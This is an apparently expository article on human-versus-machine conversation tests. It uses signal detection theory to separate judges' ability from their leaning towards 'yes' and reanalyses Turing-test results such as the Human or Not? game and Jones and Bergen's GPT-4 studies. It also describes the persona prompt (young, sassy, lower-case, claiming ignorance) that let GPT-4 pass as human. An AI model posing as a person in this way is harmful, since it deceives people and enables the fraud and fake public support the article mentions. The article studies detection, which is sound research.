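# Confirming a trait and ruling it out: what judges in human-versus-machine conversation tests can tell

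## What the claim says and how conversation tests are run

In a conversation test, a judge decides from text alone whether another party has some trait, such as being human, being blind, living in a particular town or knowing a particular science. The best-known example is the Turing test, where the trait is being human and some of the candidates are machines. Sociologists and psychologists run similar tests with people in every role, for example to see whether a sighted person can pass for a blind one. Judges often identify a larger share of those who have the trait than of those who lack it, which suggests a general claim that people are better at confirming a trait than at ruling it out. That claim can mean at least four things, some of which could be true while others are false, and some of the evidence goes against it.

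The positive status is the trait that the judge has to confirm. A holder has this trait, while a pretender lacks it and tries to pass as having it. The judge may be a person or an AI model. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same terms in an experiment with blind and sighted people, but calls the holder a "non-pretender".

### Turing's game

The mathematician Alan Turing set the pattern for these tests. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes an "imitation game" played by a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in another room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and then says which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting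 that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can do the same. They answer by teleprinter so that their voices don't identify them. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss.

The players may boast about their strength or heroism as much as they like, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration. This rule keeps physical differences from affecting a test of minds. It also means that when the trait in question is an ability to do something, the interrogator has only what the players say about it.

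Two years later, Turing changed the arrangement in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with Max Newman, Geoffrey Jefferson and Richard Braithwaite. A jury replaces the interrogator, and each juror questions a single hidden player who may be a person or a machine. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) points out that Turing gave few further details, but he did allow the judge to ask anything and the machine to use "all sorts of tricks". In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot observes that these tricks include posing as a foreigner who knows little of the local culture and vocabulary. A machine can thus claim to be human and excuse gaps in its knowledge by saying it isn't local.

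Turing left the scoring open. The entry on the Turing test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) lists three rival rules. One takes its threshold from Turing's forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Another passes any machine that interrogators pick as the human more often than chance, and a third compares the interrogator's errors with those in the game between a man and a woman. Under all three rules, a single verdict can't settle whether a machine passes. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that the "average interrogator" is a mathematical abstraction, the mean of many judges' verdicts, rather than a particular person of middling talent. Someone chatting with a stranger has only their own verdict, and a rate measured over many judges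 does not apply to it without further assumptions.

A machine passes when judges mistake it for a human, and Turing treated that mistake as evidence that the machine can think. Failing would prove little. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does, and he called this objection "a very strong one". He answered only that nobody need worry about it if some machine does play the game well. Success is therefore sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so the test can confirm that a machine thinks but can't rule it out.

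### Three formats

Experimenters since Turing have used three formats.

In a one-at-a-time test the judge meets one party and answers yes or no. Turing knew an everyday version, the oral examination or viva voce, which examiners use to discover whether a candidate understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) describes a modern example, for which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen recruited 500 people. One group played human witnesses and were told to persuade the interrogator that they were human. The rest were interrogators, who each questioned a single witness, human or machine, for up to five minutes through an interface that looked like a messaging app, then gave a verdict, a degree of confidence and a reason. The format is easy to run, and the result does not depend on how humanlike a third player is. But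 Turing noticed in 1952 that a juror afraid of the embarrassment of being fooled by a machine might answer "machine" every time. That juror would identify every machine correctly without being able to tell machines from humans, and would misjudge every human.

In a side-by-side test the judge talks to a holder and a pretender at the same time and picks which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, returned to this 1950 arrangement, showing the two conversations on a split screen. They give several reasons for preferring it. The judge can compare the machine with an actual person instead of a mental picture of one. The judge also knows the base rate, that exactly half the parties are holders, and so cannot call everybody human. The two kinds of test also support different conclusions, since a machine that does well alone is easily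 mistaken for a human, while one that judges pick as the human half the time against a real person is indistinguishable from one.

However, Arsal and colleagues point out that when judges compare two answers, strong evidence for one need not be evidence against the other, since both may be strong or both weak. A dull local may lose to a lively impostor even though the judge would have accepted both if they had been judged separately. Arsal and colleagues therefore showed their judges one answer at a time. They also posed a single question themselves, about crossing a street, because questions written by judges vary in difficulty, which affects the answers.

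In the third format, the judge reads the transcript of a conversation that somebody else conducted. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 500 transcripts from an earlier one-at-a-time test to new human readers (a "displaced" test) and to AI models (an "inverted" test). A reader cannot follow up an evasive reply, ask a trick question or notice how long an answer took. However, most people encounter many online conversations only as onlookers.

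Judges can read transcripts singly or in pairs, so this format overlaps with the other two. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) contains 557 pairs from Jones and Bergen's split-screen games, and an AI judge has to say which conversation in each pair had a human witness. Judges can also test for a status other than being human. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* describes a test of the sociologist Harry Collins, who claimed to have mastered the language of gravitational-wave physics. One physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist through a go-between who hid the addresses. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's, and tried to identify it.

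### Four outcomes of a yes-or-no verdict

Suppose a resident of a small town runs an online group for the people who live there. A stranger asks to join, and after the two exchange messages for five minutes, the resident has to decide whether the stranger is from the town. There are four possible outcomes.

| | The partner is from the town (holder) | The partner is not (pretender) |
|---|---|---|
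| The resident answers yes | Hit: a local gets in | False alarm: an outsider gets in |
| The resident answers no | Miss: a local stays out | Correct rejection: an outsider stays out |

The recognition rate is the share of holders the judge accepts. The rejection rate is the share of pretenders the judge refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share the judge accepts. Each rate is calculated within one column of the table. The resident does not know which column the stranger belongs in, so he or she has to compare the entries in a row.

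The labels depend on which status the researcher calls positive. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people worked in groups of three and then said which teammates were AI. A "hit" there is an AI correctly identified, and a "false alarm" is a human taken for an AI. If human were the positive status, the same hit would be a correct rejection and the same false alarm a miss. Participants could also answer "Not sure", which doesn't fit any cell in the table. Anyone comparing numbers from two studies has to check which status each one calls positive and whether it allowed answers like "Not sure".

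### Four claims in one sentence

"People are better at confirming than at ruling out" can express any of the following:

1. A claim about rates: the recognition rate is higher than the rejection rate.
2. A claim about the task: judges tell holders from pretenders better when they look for the holder than when they look for the pretender.
3. A claim about trust: a yes verdict deserves more trust than a no verdict.
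4. A claim about proof: a conversation can establish that a trait is present but never that it is absent.

The claim about rates comes from one-at-a-time tests such as *Human or Not?* (2023), a very large online game whose designers counted separately how often players identified human partners and how often they identified bots. The claim about the task needs a different design. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues showed judges pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by an AI model. Judges had to find the human answer in some trials and the AI answer in others. The two tasks are logically equivalent because finding one answer also identifies the other, so any difference in success must come from how the judge searches.

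The town example shows how much the four claims differ. Suppose first that everything a local knows is also on the internet, so no right answer proves that someone is a local, but that some mistakes, such as placing the town on the coast when it is far inland, do expose an outsider. The claim about proof is then false. Suppose also, for now, that it makes no difference whether the resident is looking for locals or outsiders.

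Suppose 100 locals and 100 outsiders apply. The resident is good-natured, accepting 90 of the locals and refusing 60 of the outsiders, so the claim about rates is true. But the resident has said yes 130 times and was right in 90 of them, about 69 per cent, and has said no 70 times and was right in 60, about 86 per cent. The claim about trust is therefore false, because someone who says yes easily says it to many of the wrong people. If a suspicious resident accepts only 60 locals and refuses 90 outsiders, the claim about rates is false and the claim about trust is true. The mix of applicants also matters. If 900 locals and 100 outsiders apply to the good-natured resident, who accepts and refuses the same shares as before, about 95 per cent of the yes verdicts are right but only 40 per cent of the no verdicts are.

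Suppose the applicants come in pairs, one local and one outsider. The resident picks correctly in 75 pairs out of 100 when asked "Which of you is from here?" and in 65 when asked "Which of you is not?", so the claim about the task is true. But under either question, every choice accepts one applicant and refuses the other. The resident therefore identifies locals correctly exactly as often as outsiders, and a yes is right exactly as often as a no, so the claims about rates and trust are both false.

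The claim about proof can also be true on its own. Imagine that the town's people share some knowledge that no outsider could have picked up, but the town has so many newcomers and commuters that no gap in anyone's knowledge rules them out. A conversation can then establish that someone belongs, but never that someone does not. Yet the resident might never think to ask the telling question and might judge by general impression instead, accepting 80 of 100 locals and refusing 80 of 100 outsiders, whichever group the resident is looking for. The two rates would be equal, and both verdicts would deserve equal trust. What a conversation could reveal can therefore differ from what a judge learns from it. Zhao and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a failure of encoding, where the text carries no information about who produced it, and a failure of readout, where the information is there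 but the judge misses it.

Even the claim about rates leaves the cause open. The good-natured resident may be good at recognizing locals or may just tend to say yes. Distinguishing these explanations requires separate measures of a judge's ability to tell locals from outsiders (sensitivity) and tendency to favor one answer (the criterion).

### When an AI system claims the trait

This matters in practice when an AI system makes the claim. Hager and colleagues mention fraud, misinformation and fake public support among the harms that machines can do while posing as people, and cite the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. In *AI can seem more human than real humans*, a UC San Diego statement about the split-screen experiments, Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human.

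When the status is humanity, an AI system is a pretender by definition, so every yes it receives is an error. When the status is expertise, a hospital may want to find out whether a system that talks like a cardiologist is a holder or a pretender, and no label on the system settles that. Local knowledge falls in between. A chatbot's claim to have grown up in the town is false, but its claim to know the town well may be true, and the same five minutes of chat could support either claim.

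Suppose a company announces that doctors, chatting with its system, took it for a colleague four times out of five. Whether this is impressive or worthless depends on how often the same doctors accept a real colleague and how often they accept a layman with a search engine. The company might add that its judges recognised nearly all the real doctors, but judges who say yes readily can achieve a high recognition rate without any skill. A hospital needs to know how likely a candidate is to have the expertise when judges say yes. That depends on how many times more often judges say yes to candidates with the expertise than to those without it (a likelihood ratio), and on how common real experts are among the candidates. A company that relies on the claim about proof can make its case even more easily, because it can count each good conversation as establishing expertise and dismiss each bad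 one as inconclusive.

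## How to separate a judge's ability from a leaning towards yes

Signal detection theory gives one measure of how well a judge tells holders from pretenders and another of the judge's leaning towards yes or no. Engineers and mathematicians developed it in the 1950s for signals passing through noisy channels, and Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) is the classic account for psychologists. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, the selection of job applicants and jury verdicts among the theory's uses. Like conversation tests, these all require somebody to sort people into two kinds on imperfect evidence.

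### Impressions and a cut-off

The resident who decides which strangers may join the town's online group forms a strong or weak impression that each applicant is local. A street name, a joke about the bus and a slow answer to a question about the school all affect that impression. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone looking down a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps, smells a trace of perfume and sees a vague outline. According to the theory, the observer combines all this into a single number, the strength of the evidence that a person is there.

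That strength varies even among parties of the same kind. One local may have lived in the town for forty years and another for three months, and some outsiders have studied the map. The resident's attention also drifts, so the same answers might leave a stronger impression one evening than the next. A graph of how often each strength occurs would therefore have two overlapping humps, one for outsiders and one for locals, with the locals' hump further to the right, where impressions are stronger. In the standard version of the theory, both humps are bell curves (normal distributions) of the same width.

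The resident turns an impression into a verdict by setting a cut-off and saying yes to anyone who gives a stronger impression than that. The recognition rate is the share of the locals' curve to the right of the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the outsiders' curve there. Moving the cut-off left raises both rates, and moving it right lowers both. The resident can recognise more locals while admitting fewer outsiders only if the two curves overlap less.

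### The two measures

An experimenter has only the two rates and can't see the curves or the cut-off. But if the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, the experimenter can use the two rates to calculate how far apart the curves are and where the cut-off lies. The distance is measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely values scatter around their average. About two thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its average.

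The function z(p) gives the point on the bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the average. Half the curve lies to the left of the average, so z(0.50) is 0. z(0.80) is 0.84, and because the curve is symmetrical, z(0.20) is −0.84. Spreadsheets have a built-in function for calculating z.

If a judge accepts 80 per cent of holders, the cut-off must lie 0.84 standard deviations below the holders' average. The false-alarm rate gives the distance between the cut-off and the pretenders' average in the same way. Subtracting one distance from the other leaves the distance between the two averages, which is the sensitivity:

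d' = z(recognition rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The criterion says how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −[z(recognition rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

A judge with a d' of 0 can't tell the two kinds apart. A negative c means the cut-off lies to the left of the midpoint, so the judge leans towards yes, and a positive c means the judge leans towards no.

Published values of c are not always comparable, because papers define it differently. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning, and Landy measures c from the average of the pretenders' curve instead of the midpoint. The sign of c also depends on which status counts as positive. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, count a correctly identified lie as a hit, so they would describe a judge who believes everyone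 as leaning towards no. If honesty were the positive status, the same verdicts would give the same d', but c would change sign.

### Two judges with the same ability

Suppose two judges each meet 100 holders and 100 pretenders, one at a time.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Holders accepted | 80 | 50 |
| Pretenders accepted | 50 | 20 |
| z(recognition rate) | 0.84 | 0 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | 0 | −0.84 |
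| d' | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| c | −0.42 | +0.42 |

Judge A and Judge B tell holders from pretenders equally well, and differ only in how strong an impression they require before saying yes. A recognises 80 per cent of holders but rejects only half the pretenders, while B recognises only half the holders but rejects 80 per cent of pretenders. This difference makes A seem talented at confirming the trait and B at ruling it out. If both moved their cut-offs to the midpoint between the average impressions made by holders and pretenders, each cut-off would lie 0.42 standard deviations from either average, and each judge would be right about 66 per cent of the time with both groups. A judge who combined A's recognition rate with B's rejection rate would have a d' of 1.68, twice that of either.

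The good-natured and suspicious residents of the earlier example are another such pair. The good-natured resident accepts 90 per cent of locals and 40 per cent of outsiders, and the suspicious one accepts 60 and 10 per cent. Both have a d' of 1.53, but c is −0.51 for the first and +0.51 for the second.

A leaning towards yes can have little effect on overall accuracy. Judges A and B are both right in 65 per cent of their verdicts, only about one percentage point below what they would score with no leaning, although A's two rates differ by 30 points. Zloteanu and Vuorre object to percentages of correct answers because these mix ability with leaning, but *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, which reanalyses 32,776 judgements of truths and lies by 2,349 people, finds that overall accuracy and sensitivity are almost perfectly correlated. Both can be right, because overall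 accuracy is a tolerable guide to ability when holders and pretenders are equally common and the leaning is moderate. The separate rates for holders and pretenders are a poor guide even then, and the claim that people are better at confirming depends on those rates.

A judge's d' also depends on the pretenders. Better-prepared pretenders leave stronger impressions, which moves their curve to the right and lowers the d' of every judge who meets them. In a conversation test, d' can even fall below zero, because pretenders are trying to be convincing and may do it better than the average holder. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to chance or to people mixing up the response buttons, which makes sense when the task is to detect a faint tone, but those aren't the only possible causes here.

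### What moves the cut-off

A leaning is not necessarily a mistake. Landy works out where a judge should put the cut-off to get the best results on average. The judge should ask how many times likelier an impression of this strength is to come from a holder than from a pretender, and say yes when that ratio exceeds

(share of pretenders / share of holders) × (stakes with a pretender / stakes with a holder)

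The stakes with a holder or a pretender are the difference in value between judging one correctly (accepting a holder or refusing a pretender) and judging one wrongly. If holders and pretenders are equally common and the stakes are the same for both, the threshold is 1. The judge should then say yes wherever the holders' curve is higher than the pretenders' curve, which puts the cut-off at the midpoint.

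Judge A's cut-off corresponds to a ratio of about 0.70. That would be ideal for someone who expects 59 out of 100 parties to be holders and minds both kinds of error equally, or for someone who expects equal numbers of holders and pretenders but thinks turning away a holder is 1.4 times as bad as admitting a pretender. Judge B's cut-off suits someone who expects only 41 holders out of 100. So a modest difference in how many holders two judges expect can make one look like a specialist in confirming and the other like a specialist in ruling out.

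The less a judge can learn from the conversation, the more the cut-off should depend on these expectations. If three quarters of the parties were holders, a judge with the ability of A and B should accept 96 per cent of the holders and 81 per cent of the pretenders. The judge would miss most pretenders but be right about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent with the cut-off at the midpoint.

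Expectations and stakes can also pull in opposite directions. Landy gives the example of an airport screener, who almost never sees a bomb and so has reason to demand strong evidence, but for whom missing one would be a disaster. When experimenters make one kind of case more common or one kind of error more serious, people usually move their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough. One explanation Landy mentions is that people work with distorted probabilities. In 1952, Turing imagined a juror who answers "machine" every time without proper thought, which is the most extreme leaning towards no. Both of that juror's rates are zero, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers would then set d' at 0.

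Anyone who wants to improve judges needs to know whether their ability or their leaning has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty. Remedies aimed at their ability to see faults would therefore fail. Similarly, a course on spotting machines would do little for judges who already notice the signs but are reluctant to accuse anybody.

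### Why a side-by-side test shows no gap

When a judge compares a holder and a pretender side by side, the judge can choose whichever leaves the stronger impression, without needing a cut-off. As with the paired applicants earlier, each choice accepts one and rejects the other, so the recognition and rejection rates are always equal. Equal rates in a side-by-side test are therefore not evidence that the gap between recognition and rejection in one-at-a-time tests is an illusion.

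What such a test does provide is a measure of ability that a leaning towards yes cannot distort. The theory also predicts how it should relate to the one-at-a-time result. The judge is in effect looking at the difference between two impressions. On average this difference is d', but because both impressions vary, its standard deviation is √2 (about 1.41) instead of 1. The judge is right whenever the difference favours the holder, which happens with a probability of

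Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. For judges A and B this comes to 72 per cent. The same ability thus yields 66 per cent in a one-at-a-time test without leaning and 72 per cent in a side-by-side test, because the judge has two pieces of evidence in place of one. Anyone who compares the raw percentages from the two formats will think that the side-by-side judges are more skilled.

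This conversion assumes that each party leaves the same impression in both formats. That may be false in a split-screen test, because the judge has to divide five minutes between two conversations or because seeing a real person next to a machine makes the machine's oddities more obvious. Judges may also lean towards one position. Landy points out that people choosing between two intervals in time often favour one of them, and a judge might likewise favour the left half of a screen. This lowers accuracy, but it does not favour holders over pretenders if the experimenters assign the sides at random.

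### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

A single pair of rates shows how a judge performs at one cut-off. To see what the judge would do at others, an experimenter can ask for more caution in some rounds than in others, or change the rewards. It is easier to ask how sure the judge is. Suppose a third judge, with the same ability as A and B, chooses among four answers:

| Answer | Of 100 holders | Of 100 pretenders |
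|---|---|---|
| Surely a holder | 50 | 20 |
| Probably a holder | 16 | 14 |
| Probably a pretender | 14 | 16 |
| Surely a pretender | 20 | 50 |

If only "surely a holder" counts as a yes, this judge accepts 50 holders and 20 pretenders, the same as Judge B. If "probably a holder" also counts, the totals are 66 and 34, the result of a cut-off at the midpoint. If every answer except "surely a pretender" counts, the totals are 80 and 50, the same as Judge A's. A and B therefore answer as the same person would when less cautious and more cautious, respectively.

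The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a judge's recognition rate against their false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. A judge with no ability stays on the diagonal, accepting pretenders as often as holders. Greater ability moves the curve towards the top left corner, where the judge accepts every holder and no pretender. A leaning towards yes or no affects only where on the curve the judge sits.

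The area under the curve equals the share of correct choices the judge would make in a side-by-side test. Both measure how often a randomly picked holder leaves a stronger impression than a randomly picked pretender. For the judge in the table, the area is 72 per cent. Joining the three points with straight lines gives only 70 per cent, because the true curve lies above those lines.

The shape of the ROC curve can also test the theory itself. Landy describes a rival account in which a judge either detects something or doesn't, and sometimes answers contrary to that result. This account might fit a conversation test in which a single slip reveals what the speaker is, and a judge who notices no slip can only guess. The ROC would then be two straight lines that meet at a corner, not a smooth curve.

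### When the two curves differ in width

So far both curves have had the same width, so the ROC is symmetrical. A judge who can accept 80 per cent of holders while wrongly accepting 50 per cent of pretenders can also, with a different cut-off, reject 80 per cent of pretenders while wrongly rejecting 50 per cent of holders. A judge with a real advantage in confirming would have an asymmetrical ROC, which shifting the cut-off cannot produce.

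Suppose holders vary more than pretenders. Some say things hardly any pretender could say, while others are so dull or vague that they seem to be pretending. Let the holders' curve be 25 per cent wider than the pretenders', and its average one pretender standard deviation higher. A strict judge who accepts only 5 pretenders in 100 will recognise about 30 holders in 100. A lenient judge who refuses only 5 holders in 100 will rule out about 15 pretenders in 100. At the same 5 per cent error rate, the strict judge therefore confirms about twice as many holders as the lenient judge rules out pretenders. If the curves were equally wide, the two numbers would be the same.

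Differences of this size occur in memory experiments, where people have to say which items they have seen before. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein report in *Stop using d′ and start using da* that the curve for old items in these experiments is on average 25 per cent wider than the curve for new ones. The same may not hold for conversations, where either curve could be the wider one. A machine that always writes in the same manner would have a narrow curve, whereas pretenders who range from brilliant to hopeless would have a wide one.

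The usual formula gives misleading results in such cases. The strict and the lenient judge in the example face the same two curves and have the same ability, but the strict one gets a d' of 1.13 and the lenient one a d' of 0.59. An experimenter would conclude that the strict judge is nearly twice as good. Levi and colleagues simulated thousands of experiments in which two groups had equal ability and different leanings. A sound measure should show a difference in ability in about 5 per cent of them, by chance. With d' and other common measures the figure was far higher, and it rose to 100 per cent as the samples and the number of trials grew. They recommend a measure called da, which takes account of the widths of both curves and which, with a few minor exceptions, was unaffected by leaning.

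Unequal widths can also produce a gap between the recognition and rejection rates without any leaning, and the gap can favour recognition even when ruling out is easier. If the example is reversed so that the pretenders have the wider curve, a judge who wrongly refuses 5 holders in 100 can catch 30 pretenders in 100, but a judge who wrongly accepts 5 pretenders in 100 can recognise only 15 holders in 100. Ruling out is therefore easier. Yet a judge who says yes wherever the holders' curve is higher, which is the best rule when both kinds are equally common and the stakes are equal, will accept 76 per cent of holders and refuse 59 per cent of pretenders. These rates make the judge look better at confirming, and the formula for c would give −0.24, which would normally be read as a leaning towards yes.

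One recognition rate and one false-alarm rate are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Hautus, Macmillan and Creelman's standard handbook, *Detection Theory* (2022), calls one-at-a-time tests single-interval tasks. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that an experimenter who collects only yes-or-no answers in such a task cannot check whether the curves are equally wide. With confidence ratings, the experimenter can check by converting both rates to z at each cut-off and plotting them. If the curves are bell-shaped, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the width of the pretenders' curve divided by the width of the holders' curve. A slope of 1 means equal widths, and the memory experiments give about 0.8. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, use response times to correct for unequal widths.

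### Pooling many judges

All these calculations need many verdicts from each judge, and conversation tests seldom provide them. A judge who meets five holders and accepts all five has a recognition rate of 1, for which z is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction, which adds half a yes and one trial to the counts for each kind of party before calculating the rates. Five out of five then becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92 per cent.

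Experimenters often pool all their judges' verdicts instead, but this biases d' when the judges have different cut-offs. Pooling A and B gives a recognition rate of 65 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 35 per cent, so the pooled d' is 0.77, although each judge's d' is 0.84. If their cut-offs were further apart, at −1.5 and +1.5, the pooled d' would be only 0.28. The pooled c would be 0, as though neither judge had any leaning, even though one accepts nearly everybody and the other nearly nobody. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore advise pooling only people with similar ability and similar leanings.

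In some tests, d' can be calculated only for all the judges together. Each interrogator in Jones and Bergen's one-at-a-time test of GPT-4 questioned a single witness, so no interrogator had both a recognition rate and a false-alarm rate. If cut-offs vary from judge to judge, the pooled d' understates how well a typical judge tells people from machines. Pooling also understates the typical leaning, but it can't create a false one as long as the cut-offs scatter evenly around the midpoint.

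The parties differ from one another, as the judges do. Zloteanu and Vuorre note that some people seem dishonest whether or not they are lying, so the result of an experiment with few speakers may depend on which ones took part. They recommend a statistical model called a generalized linear mixed model, which uses the individual verdicts to estimate each judge's ability and leaning while allowing for differences between speakers. Where a judge has given only a few verdicts, the model also uses other judges' verdicts, so the experimenter doesn't have to pool them all as if they came from one person.

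## How often judges recognise people and how often machines

The first public Turing tests used too few people as witnesses to measure how often judges recognise a human being. Hugh Loebner sponsored an annual contest, first held in 1991, in which judges chatted with hidden programs and hidden people, known as confederates. In 2003 there were eight programs but only two confederates, and nine judges spent five minutes with each. The 18 verdicts on human beings were therefore all about the same two people, so one confederate who wrote stiffly could have spoilt half of them. Shieber had already argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993) that the first contest's design prevented any useful outcome.

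The contests did show that judges can mistake a person for a machine. In 1991, a judge decided that one of the confederates, a Shakespeare enthusiast answering questions about the plays, knew too much about them to be human. This kind of mistake came to be called the confederate effect. Its counterpart is the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a simple program with human qualities, named after a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If human is the positive status, the confederate effect produces misses and the ELIZA effect produces false alarms. Misses are common in the larger text tests since 2023, where judges have taken 27 to 34 per cent of the people they talked to for machines.

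### A game with ten million guesses

The company AI21 Labs got a large sample by turning the test into an online game, *Human or Not?*. In its first month, the game attracted more than 1.5 million players, who made over 10 million guesses. A chat lasted two minutes, and players had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, so each side usually sent four or five messages. Players guessed correctly 73 per cent of the time when their partner was human and 60 per cent of the time when it was a bot. These rates give a d' of 0.87, which indicates a fair ability to tell people from bots, and a c of −0.18, which indicates a mild leaning towards "human".

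With so many guesses, chance hardly affects these figures, but the design of the game does. When two humans were paired, each was judging the other, and many imitated bots for fun. One player demanded proof that the other was human and, when asked how to give it, replied, "As an AI Language Model, I cannot suggest a solution". Anyone who took such a player for a bot was counted as failing to recognise a human. If everyone had tried to seem human, the recognition rate would presumably have been higher than 73 per cent and the gap wider. AI21 tried to limit the problem by not telling players what their partners had guessed about them.

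Players were right 73 per cent of the time with human partners, 60 per cent with bots and 68 per cent overall, which implies that about three partners in five were human. A player who always answered "human" would therefore have been right about 60 per cent of the time, not far below players' actual rate.

The 60 per cent figure for bots is an average over a varied set. AI21 used several language models, including GPT-4, and gave the bots names, jobs, local news and spelling mistakes. Some bots left the chat in response to offensive messages. The average can't show whether judges find some bots easy to reject and others almost impossible.

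### The same cut-off against weak and strong machines

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, compared machines separately. They criticised the AI21 game for its short chats, for making judges spend time defending their own humanity, and for lacking a weak machine as a baseline. On their own website, an interrogator and a witness talked for up to five minutes. The machine witnesses included ELIZA and 45 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with different instructions and settings. Jones and Bergen excluded some games, mostly because the interrogator's last three opponents had all been machines, and players reported that such a run made them expect another machine. This left 4,730 games, 793 of them with a human witness.

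Interrogators recognised 66 per cent of the human witnesses. How often they rejected machines depended on the machine:

| Machine witness | Games | Accepted as human (%) | Rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best prompt | 855 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4, "Sierra" | 90 | 39 | 61 |
| GPT-4, "Quebec" | 92 | 35 | 65 |
| GPT-4, "November" | 446 | 31 | 69 |
| ELIZA | 171 | 22 | 78 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt from the AI21 game | 43 | 21 | 79 |
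| GPT-4, worst prompt | 18 | 6 | 94 |

The recognition rate exceeds the rejection rate whenever the percentage of holders accepted and the percentage of pretenders accepted add up to more than 100. Judges accepted 66 per cent of people, so they look better at confirming than at ruling out when a machine passes more than 34 per cent of the time, and worse when it passes less often. Quebec and November fall on opposite sides of that threshold, although they used the same model and prompt and differed only in temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's wording is. The four-point difference between them could easily be chance. The prompt from the AI21 game also falls on the opposite side from the game's own average, though 43 games are too few to give a precise rate.

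The best prompt told GPT-4 to be young, sassy and brief, to type mostly in lower case, and to admit that it didn't know much and was bad at maths. The Shakespeare enthusiast had failed to convince a judge by knowing too much, and this prompt kept GPT-4 from making the same mistake.

Players on a public website choose to take part and may play many times, and the site deliberately matched them more often with the machines that were doing well. The 2024 experiment avoided these complications by paying 500 people to play one game each and assigning their roles at random. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports that interrogators judged 67 per cent of people to be human, compared with 54 per cent of GPT-4 witnesses, 50 per cent of GPT-3.5 witnesses and 22 per cent of ELIZA witnesses. They therefore recognised people much more often than they rejected GPT-4 (46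 per cent), but less often than they rejected ELIZA (78 per cent).

These figures are rough because there were about a hundred games for each kind of witness. GPT-4's pass rate could plausibly be between 44 and 63 per cent and ELIZA's between 15 and 31, and the rate for people is similarly uncertain. This experiment alone would leave the reversal against ELIZA in doubt, but the 2023 games, with far more verdicts on human witnesses, produced almost exactly the same result. In those games, judges recognised people 66 per cent of the time and ELIZA 78 per cent.

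The experimenters assigned interrogators at random, and none of them knew which kind of witness to expect, so on average those who met ELIZA must have begun no more suspicious than the rest, with the same cut-off. The verdicts differed because the witnesses made different impressions. A recognition rate of 67 per cent places the cut-off 0.44 standard deviations below the average impression left by people. GPT-4's average was only 0.34 below people's, still above the cut-off, so more than half of the GPT-4 witnesses cleared it. Most of ELIZA's conversations did not, because its average was 1.21 below people's.

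The criterion c changes from −0.27 against GPT-4 to +0.17 against ELIZA because it is measured from a midpoint that moves when the pretender is weaker. Its value depends on both the judges and the pretender, so a negative c is not enough to show that the judges are generally credulous. Across all four groups, assuming they were the same size, interrogators said "human" in about 48 per cent of games, although only a quarter of the witnesses were human.

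The version published in 2025 adds a replication with undergraduates and a newer model, GPT-4o, using the same prompt. According to the abstract of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, the students accepted 71 per cent of people and 77 per cent of the GPT-4o witnesses as human. They recognised people three times as often as they rejected machines, 71 per cent against 23. But the 71 per cent alone does not show that they could tell people from machines, because they accepted the machine slightly more often, which gave them a d' of −0.19.

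### Judges who only read or listen

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges, across three language tasks and three visual ones. The judges saw one response at a time, half from people and half from machines. In the conversation task, the human judges correctly identified 66 per cent of people and 47 per cent of machines. For captions describing a picture, the figures were 67 and 46 per cent. These are nearly the same as in the 2024 test of GPT-4, although writing captions is a different task from conversation and most of the caption models were much simpler than GPT-4.

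The third language task asked for a single word in response to another word. One word can carry little evidence of who produced it, and d' was only 0.13. The judges still accepted 58 per cent of the human words as human, along with 53 per cent of the machine ones. Judges can therefore accept more than half of the human responses as human even when they can barely distinguish them from machine responses. Zhang and colleagues also told one group of judges that half the responses came from people, but this made no significant difference to the verdicts.

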